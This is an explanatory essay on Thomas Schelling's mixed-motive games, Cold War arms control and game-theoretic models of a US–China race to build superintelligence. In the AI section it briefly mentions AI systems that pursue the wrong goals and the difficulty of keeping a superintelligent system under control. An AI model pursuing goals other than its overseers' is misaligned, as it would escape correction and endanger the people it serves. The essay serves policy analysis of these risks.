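# Schelling's mixed-motive games and the AI race

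## Games that mix conflict and common interest

In a mixed-motive game, the parties want partly different things but depend on one another to avoid outcomes they would all regret. In a strike, for example, the employer and the union fight over wages, but neither gains if the firm goes bankrupt. The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its classic statement in 1960, while the United States and the Soviet Union were each building the means to destroy the other, and it became a foundation of nuclear arms control. The idea now underlies the dispute over whether the United States and China, or competing AI companies, are bound to race to build the most capable AI, because much of that dispute is about which game the rivals are playing.

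Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that most conflicts are bargaining situations, since each side's success depends on what the other decides. Pure conflict, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, would arise only in a war of extermination. Even enemies at war usually share an interest in limiting the damage. "Winning" therefore means doing well by one's own values, which a country can sometimes do by accommodating an enemy. Deterrence also combines conflict with common interest, because a threat to destroy an attacker works only if the enemy expects that not attacking will keep it safe.

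It is not obvious that the interests enemies share are inseparable from their conflict. John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had served as a minister in Britain's post-war Labour government, told Schelling that he had not grasped this until he read the book. He knew that enemies could have interests in common, but he had assumed that one could separate those interests from the conflict and deal with them on their own.

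Schelling classified games by plotting each possible outcome as a point on a graph, with one player's payoff (a number for how much that player values the outcome) on each axis. In a zero-sum game, all the points lie on a line that slopes down, so the players disagree about which of any two outcomes is better. In a coordination game, the line slopes up, so the players rank all outcomes alike and only need to match their choices. A mixed-motive game has at least one pair of outcomes that the players rank differently and at least one that they rank the same way. Schelling treated the two pure types as limiting cases of a wide range of mixed-motive games, for which he also suggested the names "precarious partnership" and "incomplete antagonism". "Mixed" describes the relation between the players, each of whom may be clear about his own preferences.

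Schelling imagines Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, out of contact, each deciding whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they meet, the game is zero-sum. If both win by meeting, wherever that happens, it is a coordination game. If both win by meeting but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, it is a mixed-motive game, because they need each other but prefer different meeting places. In all three versions, each man has to guess what the other expects him to do.

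### Why threats and promises matter

If Holmes and Moriarty could telephone each other, the effect would depend on which version of the game they were playing. In the zero-sum game a call is useless because anything Moriarty gained by talking would be Holmes's loss. Holmes should refuse to talk and pick the strategy with the best guaranteed result, choosing at random if necessary. In the coordination game, one call is enough for them to agree on a station. In the mixed game a call helps both men, but they also compete over which station to choose. If Holmes can announce his station and then cut the line, Moriarty's best reply is to go there.

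Freedom of choice can be a handicap in a mixed-motive game. Schelling defined a threat as a declaration that one will do something one would plainly rather not do when the time came. Nobody has reason to believe it unless the threatener has lost the option of backing out. Promises have the same weakness, and a threat usually needs a promise beside it. Police seeking informers, for example, offer immunity as well as threatening pursuit. Schelling also rejected the view, which he found in a leading textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a plausible threat must hurt the victim more than the threatener. He held that a threat works if the victim believes it and prefers to comply.

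The secret ballot is Schelling's neatest example of a weakness that helps the person who has it. A voter who cannot prove how he voted cannot be bullied over his vote, because the bully cannot tell whether the threat worked.

### Four standard games

Game theorists analyse such situations using dominant strategies and Nash equilibria. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. The usual reason for studying equilibria, as Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, is that if everyone expected any other pattern of behaviour, the expectation would be self-defeating, because at least one player would do better by departing from it.

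Four two-player games recur in writing about arms races. In each, a player either holds back or competes. The numbers below are illustrative payoffs to one player. The games are symmetric, so the other player faces the same payoffs, and the payoff is always 0 when both compete.

| Game | Both hold back | Compete alone | Hold back alone | Both compete | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
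| Stag hunt | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Both hold back, or both compete |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Both compete |
| Chicken | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | One competes and the other gives way |
| Deadlock | −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Both compete |

In the prisoner's dilemma, competing is the dominant strategy, and two players who follow their interests each get 0 when they could each have had 1. Competing is also dominant in deadlock, but the players lose nothing by it because both prefer joint competition to joint restraint. By Schelling's definition, deadlock still has a common interest, though it gives neither player a reason to negotiate restraint.

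The stag hunt has no dominant strategy. Each player wants to do what the other does, so the result depends on what each expects the other to do. Myerson imagines two islands with the same resources and equally rational inhabitants, one peaceful and prosperous, the other aggressive and poor. They differ because people on each island expect their neighbours to behave as they have before. Someone on the poor island who turns peaceful alone becomes a victim of the others.

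In chicken, unlike in a stag hunt, each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. Baliga and Sjöström (2017), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, attribute conflict in a stag hunt to lost trust and conflict in chicken to failed deterrence. Commitment is also most useful in chicken. Suppose one player visibly arranges to lose 1 whenever he holds back. His payoffs for holding back fall from 1 and 0.5 to 0 and −0.5, so competing becomes dominant for him. His rival sees this and gives way, because 0.5 is better than 0. The first player gets 1.5 and never incurs the penalty, so he benefits from having made some of his own outcomes worse.

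Promises can become believable without any such device if the players will meet again. Two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma are not enough, because nobody has a reason to keep his word in the last round. Myerson instead follows the prisoner's dilemma with a stag hunt. With the numbers above, a player who cheats in the first round gains 0.5 but loses 1 in the second, because both players then compete. This punishment is believable because competing is an equilibrium of the stag hunt when both players do it.

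Most game theorists of the 1950s followed John von Neumann in asking what groups of players could secure by cooperating, and left aside questions of timing and commitment. Myerson credits Schelling's book with much of the change from this approach. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who turned Nash's equilibrium into the field's main tool, both acknowledged the book's influence. In a 1961 footnote answering Schelling's criticism, Harsanyi promised to extend his theory to games without binding agreements. Selten wrote in 1964 that Schelling had raised questions about commitment that the older approach assumed away. This is good evidence that Schelling influenced two important theorists, but in 1980 he wrote that game theorists had, with a few exceptions, stayed at the mathematical frontier and left the applications alone.

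### The householder and the burglar

A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both men would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects him to shoot, and either man may fire in what he believes is self-defence.

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a RAND Corporation paper that became chapter 9 of the book, Schelling (1958) asked whether this sort of fear can multiply between two people who reason well. He first tried giving a separate probability to every layer of "he thinks I think", but this failed because each layer needed a new guess. So he reduced the uncertainty to one number for each player, here called P, which is the chance that the player attacks when he should not, through madness or accident or because the payoffs are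 not what they seem. Both players know both numbers.

The payoffs to one player are these:

| | Other holds back | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | −h |
| Attack | h | 0 |

A player who attacks alone gains h, and the victim loses h. Schelling began with h = 0.5, which makes the game a stag hunt. If each side has a 0.2 chance of attacking irrationally and both choose restraint, peace holds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two cases in which only one side attacks are equally likely and their payoffs cancel out, so choosing restraint is worth 0.64. Choosing to attack brings 0.5 unless the other side also attacks, so it is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and both players therefore hold back.

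If each chance rises to 0.8, restraint is worth only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while attacking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This turns the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking is now the better choice whatever the other player chooses, even though both would prefer 0.04 to the 0 they get when both attack.

The tipping point is easy to find. If the other side attacks with probability P, holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph and attacking is worth (1 − P)h. Restraint is better when

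(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h.

The term Ph appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

**P < 1 − h.**

The players can tolerate a P of up to 0.5 when h = 0.5, but only 0.1 when h = 0.9. The more a player gains by striking first, the less suspicion it takes to trigger a strike. If h exceeds 1, attacking alone beats peace, so attacking is the dominant strategy even for players who never make mistakes.

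One unreliable player can be enough to make both sides attack. Suppose the unreliable side's P is 0.8, the other's is 0.2, and h is again 0.5. The unreliable side would still prefer to hold back if it expected its rival to do the same (0.46 for holding back, 0.4 for attacking). But the reliable side would attack even then, because attacking yields 0.1 and holding back yields −0.14. The unreliable side foresees this and attacks too.

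A surprise attack may also fail. If it achieves surprise only with probability Q, and otherwise ends like a joint attack, then attacking alone is worth Qh on average and the condition becomes P < 1 − Qh. With h = 1.5, the players face a prisoner's dilemma when surprise is certain. When Q is 0.5, Qh falls to 0.75, so they are back in a stag hunt and the condition holds for any P below 0.25. Schelling drew the counterintuitive conclusion that a country may gain by visibly reducing its own capacity for surprise, or by paying for its enemy's alarm system. This conclusion underlies his proposals for reducing the fear of surprise attack. He compared the situation to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

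### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling looked for a spiral of fear between calculating players but did not find one. Below the threshold, each player can see that the other has no good reason to attack, so neither has reason to fear the other's fear, and the chance that a player attacks stays at P. Above the threshold, both attack at once. With h = 0.5, each player's chance of attacking stays at 0.49 if P is 0.49 on each side, but war is certain if P is 0.51. The result was the same when the players moved in turn.

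If the burglar's visible alarm frightens the householder, and fright makes the householder more likely to shoot, each man's fear increases the other's and the danger gradually grows. A committee can behave the same way without anyone panicking, because a higher risk of attack leads more of its members to vote to strike first.

A radar warning system can mistake bombers for seagulls or seagulls for bombers, and reducing one error with a given system increases the other. A government that fears attack will require less evidence before it retaliates. That lowers Q, its enemy's chance of achieving surprise, but makes a false alarm more likely, which raises P, the chance of attack that the enemy has to fear. The enemy then requires less evidence too. Whether this process settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts. If each side responds to a 1-point rise in the danger it faces by raising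 the danger to the other by half a point, an initial rise of 1 point on one side grows to about 1.3. If each responds with nine-tenths of a point, it grows to more than 5. Schelling found that even when the process settles, both sides would be safer if they agreed to require more evidence before retaliating. But neither can easily observe the rules the other will use to interpret its radar, so such an agreement is hard to enforce.

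Schelling's result for calculating players also depends on each knowing the other's P. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) drops that assumption in a model where each government knows only its own inclination to arm. Almost every kind of government likes joint restraint best, but there is a small chance of facing one that will arm regardless. Governments with only a weak preference for restraint arm because of that chance. This makes restraint riskier for governments with a slightly stronger preference, so they arm too, and so on. In the only equilibrium, an arms race is certain. This model is probably more realistic, since real governments seldom know each other's P, and it restores the multiplier that Schelling had failed to find. If the governments can talk before they choose, the risk of a race can fall close to zero even though the talk binds nobody, provided committed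 armers are rare enough.

Distinguishing these problems helps because they call for different remedies. A survey chapter, *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), uses "mistrust" for uncertainty about what kind of opponent one faces and "misperception" for uncertainty about what the opponent has done. Not knowing whether a rival is inclined to arm is an example of mistrust, and the seagull on the radar is an example of misperception. In a misunderstanding, a side misjudges how its own move looks to its rival, as when it regards a naval build-up as routine and wrongly assumes that its rival does too.

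### Brinkmanship

Schelling also described how one side can use a shared danger to put pressure on the other. A government that threatens nuclear war over a modest stake is hard to believe, since carrying out the threat would ruin that government too. A man in a rowing boat who threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows is hard to believe for the same reason. But he can rock the boat, which creates some chance of drowning that neither of them fully controls, and the companion may well start to row.

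Schelling defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, with the two rivals roped together, so that either may slip despite his best efforts and pull the other down. Even a small risk can make a rival give in. If he values the stake at 1 and disaster at minus 100, he does better to give in once the chance of disaster exceeds about 1 per cent. The one who creates the risk faces the same disaster and also wants to avoid it, but he gains an advantage by being more willing to risk it. Schelling thought the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded precisely because it was risky.

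The 2017 model by Baliga and Sjöström has a related result. When a conflict would do little harm, making it more harmful can make it more likely, because each side will concede more to avoid a fight and so becomes a more tempting target. Further increases discourage challenges only once the harm is very high. One of their examples is Nikita Khrushchev, who backed the Cuban revolution in 1960, apparently convinced that the United States would not risk a major war by invading once the Soviets had landed.

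## Arms control between enemies

Until the late 1950s, most people regarded disarmament and defence policy as separate subjects, if not opposites. Supporters of disarmament wanted far fewer weapons and ultimately none. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch plan, under which a world agency would control almost all atomic energy and inspect wherever it liked. The plan failed, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), because the Soviet Union was already working on its own bomb and had no interest in giving it up. Schelling thought that enemies could cooperate over their weapons while keeping them, and without first settling their quarrel.

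Schelling made the case for arms control between enemies in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, which the journal *Daedalus* published in autumn 1960 and reprinted in 2005. Its subject was "military collaboration with potential enemies to reduce the likelihood of war". Since American security rested on deterrence, he wanted both sides to make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, less prone to accidents and under less pressure to fire quickly. In *The Future of Arms Control* (1961), he said arms control should make war less likely, limit it if it came, and reduce the costs and risks of preparing for it, but he did not include having fewer weapons among its aims.

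Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They defined the essence of arms control as "the recognition of the common interest, of the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation" between potential enemies over their armed forces. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), Jervis calls the claim that hostile states almost always share important interests in military policy the "fundamental postulate" of arms control. Even committed cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. The idea that they had strong reasons to cooperate over weapons, where their conflict seemed greatest, was more surprising. Jervis's second postulate, that good arms control and good military policy do not conflict, makes sense only if the main purpose of armed forces is to prevent a war rather than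 to win one.

Schelling also denied that the common interest depended on trust. He thought rivals who pretended to trust each other would find it harder to see what they had in common. Ancient despots who hated one another exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called the balance of terror a modern exchange of hostages, in which each side can kill the other's population without holding it prisoner.

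### Weapons that make both sides safer

The comparison with hostages leads to the uncomfortable conclusion that missiles that can only kill civilians are less dangerous to both sides than missiles that can destroy enemy missiles. Only the second kind give their owner a reason to fire first, and the enemy knows it. Schelling therefore welcomed missile submarines on both sides, since they were hard to find and their missiles were less accurate than land-based ones. He thought the US Navy had to look for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found one first, but he hoped the search would fail.

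He also argued that two large missile forces could be safer than two small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker fires *n* missiles at each of the country's *N* missiles, about *N*/2ⁿ survive. To leave only 100, the attacker must fire *N* × log₂(*N*/100) missiles.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
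|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1/2 | 200 |
| 400 | 3/4 | 800 |
| 800 | 7/8 | 2,400 |

With 200 missiles each, either side could disarm the other. With 800 each, a side that cheated would have to hide 1,600 extra missiles to do the same. Schelling said this example was too simple to justify an arms race, and it assumes that each missile carries one warhead. If each carried three, 800 missiles could deliver 2,400 warheads and reduce an equal force to 100.

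Real weapons are also hard to classify. A reconnaissance satellite can warn a defender or find targets for an attacker. Maurer (2018) reports in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that several scholars reject dividing weapons into stabilising and destabilising ones altogether. Schelling conceded much of this in 1960 and added that an agreement based on careful distinctions could be out of date within a year. He thought negotiators could at least begin with the clearest cases, such as exposed missiles that would not survive an attack and so were useful only for striking first.

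Schelling advised improving an enemy's warning system and proposed ways to do it. Because radar cannot detect objects beyond the horizon, he suggested that each country let the other build warning posts on its soil. He also wanted Soviet observers stationed around the United States so that, during a false alarm, they could report home that no attack was under way. Inspectors usually look for cheating that a government wants to hide, but here the inspected government would want them to succeed.

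Counting weapons might slow an arms race for a similar reason. If each side feels safe until its rival has twice as many missiles, both can stop at a modest level as long as they know each other's numbers. If they have to guess, they may keep building. Schelling thought the Soviets might even want the Americans to know how few missiles the Soviets had, because an exaggerated estimate would set off an American build-up that the Soviets would have to match.

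By September 1961, US intelligence had used satellites to establish that the Soviet Union had only about four working intercontinental missiles. According to *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* (Field, 2014), the discovery made a first strike look feasible, and the presidential aide Carl Kaysen drew up a plan for one during that year's Berlin crisis. Good information can calm a government that wrongly thinks it is behind, but can also tempt a government to attack if it learns it is far ahead.

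### Restraint without a treaty

Schelling's main example of tacit bargaining was the pause in nuclear testing that began in late 1958. The governments had signed nothing and had no right to inspect each other. Each gave up the chance to improve its weapons because it expected the other to do the same, and each would probably have resumed testing if the other had. Schelling argued that this expectation is also the main thing that holds a signed agreement together, so he counted the pause as arms control. He also counted the lines that patrolling bombers did not cross and the superpowers' efforts to keep their troops from fighting each other directly.

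Tacit limits have to be simple. Two governments can each recognise that the other has stopped testing nuclear weapons altogether. But if each privately decides to test only small bombs, they will probably choose different limits, and each may think the other is cheating. For the same reason, Schelling expected a complete ban on nuclear weapons in a limited war to hold better than a limit on their size. A simple line may favour one side, but neither can accuse the other of drawing it to suit itself.

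The pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. It had lasted nearly three years without a contract and collapsed once one side no longer wanted it, as Schelling's account would predict. In 1963 the superpowers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which again drew a simple line, allowing tests underground but banning them in the atmosphere.

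In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared two informal ways of slowing an arms race, unilateral action and tacit bargaining, with formal negotiation. They used examples from nineteenth- and twentieth-century races that did not end in war. They varied what the rivals wanted and the sources of uncertainty, which included deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misread signals and weak control over one's own forces.

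The four standard games suggest why preferences matter so much. In a stag hunt, a country can start mutual restraint by visibly holding back first. In a prisoner's dilemma, holding back first invites the rival to take advantage, so restraint has to be conditional and each side has to notice cheating quickly. In chicken, holding back first amounts to giving way, and in deadlock neither gestures nor talks help. Poor intelligence is a particular problem for tacit bargaining because the rivals communicate mostly through their actions.

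### From theory to treaty

The new thinking spread quickly among specialists. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, already described a shared interest in stability as something that writers "often assumed". Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, describes how a loose network of American economists, scientists and strategists worked out the theory and how the US government adopted it as a basis for negotiation. American scientists also took it to their Soviet counterparts at private meetings. At one of these, a 1964 session of the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race.

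Adler sees the result in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each superpower to two missile-defence sites. Missile defences could make striking first more attractive, because a shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the other side had left after a first strike. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Together the two agreements left both countries open to retaliation, much as Schelling had recommended.

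This resemblance does not prove that the theory produced the treaty. The private meetings and some of Schelling's access to officials are well documented. In September 1961 he ran war games at Camp David, in which American strategists were strikingly reluctant to use nuclear weapons even on a small scale. But Field finds it hard to identify Schelling's influence on the strategic debates of the 1950s.

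Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, shows that the leaders also had other motives. Richard Nixon wanted a missile-defence programme partly as a bargaining chip. The Senate approved its funding in 1969 by a single vote, which showed him how hard it would be to outbuild the Soviets. By late 1970 the Vietnam War was going badly and he needed a diplomatic success. He later defended the agreements in the arms controllers' language, telling Congress that they reduced "the causes of fear", but he privately shared many of his critics' doubts. Adler lists other Soviet motives, including a desire to save money and secure equal status, and worry about America's technological lead. The theory probably helped to put limits on missile defence on the agenda and gave Nixon a public case for them, but it is a weaker explanation of why the two leaders signed.

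Cameron's account of the 1963 test ban is similar. Soviet leaders feared a West German bomb, and a ban on atmospheric tests made one much harder to develop. The enemies shared an interest in the ban, but that interest had little to do with the fear of surprise attack.

### Aggressors and allies

Critics of arms control objected that aggressive states cause wars, and that mutual fear is a lesser danger. Jervis contrasts 1914, when threats and insecurity helped bring on a war, with 1939, when Britain had tried to conciliate an aggressor. He replies that a war neither side wants can still break out when one side is aggressive, and that even the enemies of the Second World War refrained from using poison gas. But he grants that the more aggressive the rival, the less often good military policy will also be good arms control.

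Jervis also doubts that fear of surprise attack has caused many wars. He could hardly find a war that both sides would have called off as soon as it began. He argues that the usual analysis compares striking first with striking second and neglects how much a government values continued peace. In Schelling's surprise-attack game, if peace is worth *v* instead of 1, a government can tolerate a chance of attack of up to 1 − *h*/*v*, where *h* is the gain from striking first. With *h* at 0.5, reducing the value of peace from 1 to 0.6 lowers that limit from 0.5 to about 0.17. Peace might be worth that little to a government that expects its position to get worse, and securing missiles against attack does not change that expectation.

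Protecting allies raised another difficulty. If neither superpower could gain from starting a nuclear war, the Soviet Union might doubt that the United States would start one to defend Western Europe. The strategist Glenn Snyder called this the stability–instability paradox. Schelling and Halperin recognised the problem, but thought it could be reasonable to accept a higher risk of local war in return for a lower risk of total war. Jervis's answer relies on brinkmanship, since even a limited war could get out of control. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American aircraft against Moscow's wishes. Jervis accepts that this answer limits arms control, because leaders would be more willing to start a crisis if they thought it was perfectly safe.

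American governments did not rely on that answer alone. Cameron finds that they kept improving their missiles after each agreement, partly to convince allies that the American guarantee still held. The improvements made a disarming strike more feasible, which Schelling wanted to prevent, but they also gave countries such as West Germany less reason to build their own bombs.

### Whether the superpowers faced a prisoner's dilemma

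The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union immediately. Field argues that this position followed from game theory's usual assumptions. If players care only about themselves and an attack has some chance of destroying the enemy's forces or its will to retaliate, attacking is the dominant strategy and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Yet neither superpower attacked, even when the United States had a ten-to-one lead in intercontinental missiles. Field concludes that deterrence worked because people do not behave as the theory assumes.

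But Field's condition seems too weak. A chance of disarming the enemy makes attack the dominant strategy only if the attacker expects to end up better off than at peace. Kaysen estimated that between five and thirteen million Americans might die under his plan, and a president could reject that on selfish grounds. Some officers judged the outcome differently. Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, said that a war that left two Americans and one Russian alive would be a victory. The game is zero-sum for someone who cares only about coming out ahead of the enemy.

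Amadae's *Deterrence* (2015), a chapter on American nuclear strategy, argues that the prisoner's dilemma had disappeared by the early 1970s because both sides had forces that could survive a first strike. The United States nevertheless kept seeking an advantage at every level of fighting, and in 1980 President Jimmy Carter approved plans for winning a long nuclear war. This is strong evidence that survivable forces do not guarantee restraint. Jervis observes that if leaders believe only the stronger side is safe, the two countries' security becomes incompatible.

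Officials also sought advantage through arms control itself. Maurer notes that Britain and the United States used naval treaties between the world wars to hold Japan to six ships for every ten of theirs. He argues that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty served those who wanted disarmament, those who wanted stability and those who wanted American advantage. These cases are a good reason not to treat a treaty as proof of goodwill, but they fit a mixed-motive game well, since rivals who both gain from an agreement still compete over its terms. Schelling warned in 1960 that when negotiators narrow an agreement to a single weapon, its bias towards one side may outweigh the gains to both.

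### Schelling's verdict

In "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in late 1985, Schelling called the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He thought negotiators had since argued about the number of weapons and neglected their character, including their accuracy and how many warheads each side could aim at a target. William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, had also praised the treaty, in testimony quoted in *The SALT Process*, but he regretted that the talks had not reduced the number of offensive weapons. Schelling saw no convincing reason, apart from cost, to want fewer.

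The security analyst Michael Krepon revisited the article in *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). He blames the failure on the weapons laboratories, armed services and missile manufacturers that leaders listened to instead. He also recalls that Schelling was one of many pessimists shortly before a breakthrough in 1987, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev surprised almost everyone by agreeing to eliminate all their intermediate- and shorter-range nuclear missiles.

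Jervis credits the progress of those years mostly to liberalisation inside the Soviet Union, and less to new technology or clever proposals. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of the American negotiator Paul Nitze, puts more weight on Reagan's re-election, which it says brought the Soviets back to negotiations. Both explanations depend on who was in power and what they wanted, which Schelling's games take as given.

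## Five views of the US–China AI race

Analysts of AI also disagree mainly about what the US and Chinese governments want and what each fears from the other. The prize is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Even analysts who agree that the two countries are competing for it model the competition as different games.

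### Winning comes first

The case for racing starts from the belief that whoever builds superintelligence first may gain an irreversible lead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Donald Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and in July 2025 the White House titled its AI strategy *Winning the Race*.

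Defenders of racing argue that a lead also improves safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down at the most dangerous moment and work on controlling its AI. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. On this view, stopping alone looks like the worst option. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Sarah Kreps, a contributor to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), goes further,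 arguing that accelerating AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work. China would have to refrain from attacking while the United States finished developing its AI, and then either accept American terms or lose a war without inflicting more harm than Americans could bear. Washington would also have to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

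If a government cares only about being ahead, the game is zero-sum. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. ψ measures how much the country minds its rival's progress, so the formula also covers milder and stronger rivalry. The table applies it to two countries, with an illustrative AI capability of 1 for a country that holds back and 2 for one that races.

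| ψ | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | Deadlock |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | Zero-sum |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

Racing is the dominant strategy in every row because it adds 1 to a country's own capability whatever the rival does. But the more each government minds its rival's progress, the more both gain from stopping together. Intensely hostile governments therefore have more to negotiate about than mildly hostile ones. At 0.5, for example, both would rather race than stop together.

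American policy does not consistently treat the contest as zero-sum. The government has repeatedly loosened chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 AI chips to China under certain conditions. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* similarly describes how Washington has attacked international efforts to coordinate AI rules while accepting more commercial cooperation with Chinese AI companies.

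### A prisoner's dilemma

Other analysts think that both countries would gain from holding back but that neither can risk it. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the contest as a series of games between the United States and China. In the model, cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but if the countries play only once, they end up sabotaging each other.

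Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each makes the rivalry worse, even repeated play, which is surprising because players who will meet again can usually punish cheating. The outlook improves only when Root includes the risks that accumulate as AI advances, such as misuse or systems that pursue the wrong goals. These risks could give the two countries a reason to cooperate, at least on stopping the technology from spreading.

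An earlier RAND model shows how large the shared risk has to be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, let each country choose between steady development and a faster kind that neglects safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

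**(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.**

The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and x is 0.25. Accelerating alone then gains 0.25 × (10 − 2) = 2. If the shared cost is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 3, the game becomes a stag hunt, and steady development by both is stable as long as each expects the other to develop steadily.

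In this model, a country always wants to accelerate if its rival does, because both face the full danger as soon as one accelerates, and joining in adds none. That is a strong assumption. If a second reckless project made disaster more likely, a country might prefer to stay out even while its rival raced.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a strategy and keep to it over many rounds, any of which may produce AGI. Until then, each country earns ordinary returns from its AI. Steady development by both is stable if

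**((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,**

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C is a country's return when both develop steadily, and F is its return when it accelerates alone. With the numbers above and a shared cost of 1, the bracket equals 1. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, C has to exceed F by only about 0.11. If the chance is 50 per cent, C has to exceed F by 1. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI still seems distant, which is a reason to negotiate early.

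### A stag hunt

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reject the idea that a country would want to race even if its rival held back. They accept the usual premises for racing: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act rationally to survive. But they argue that these premises make racing dangerous for the country that races.

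A system that could defeat any army might also neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, so the rival would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the system was finished. If the rival's spies can get in, it can copy the work and keep up, but keeping them out gives it more reason to attack.

The military advantage would also have to arrive suddenly, because a slow advance would give others time to catch up or intervene. But a sudden jump leaves engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the United States won the race and kept the system under control, a few people would have the means to overpower the country's institutions, which could end its democracy.

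In Katzke and Futerman's model, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back has an expected value of 10q, and racing has an expected value of 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. On these numbers, a country should hold back whenever q is above 1/9, even if it thinks its rival will probably race.

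The stag hunt depends mostly on its low payoff for racing alone, and another example in the same paper suggests that this payoff may be too low. In that example, the United States believes that it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence. It also believes that, if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government concerned with survival would race, since a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one. With the payoffs in their stag hunt, the same government would hold back, because restraint would be worth 8 and racing 1.8. The results differ because the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. Anyone who thinks those dangers are small has little reason to accept the stag hunt.

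Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a disaster would have to be before self-interested states would agree to a moratorium. In their model, a state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1. The harm from a catastrophe, C, falls on both states and can be greater than 1. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. The model also includes uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, σ, and the higher this is, the less a state improves its chances of winning by cutting corners.

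For two evenly matched states, their formulas give these thresholds:

| W | σ | A joint pause is stable if C is at least | A state pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
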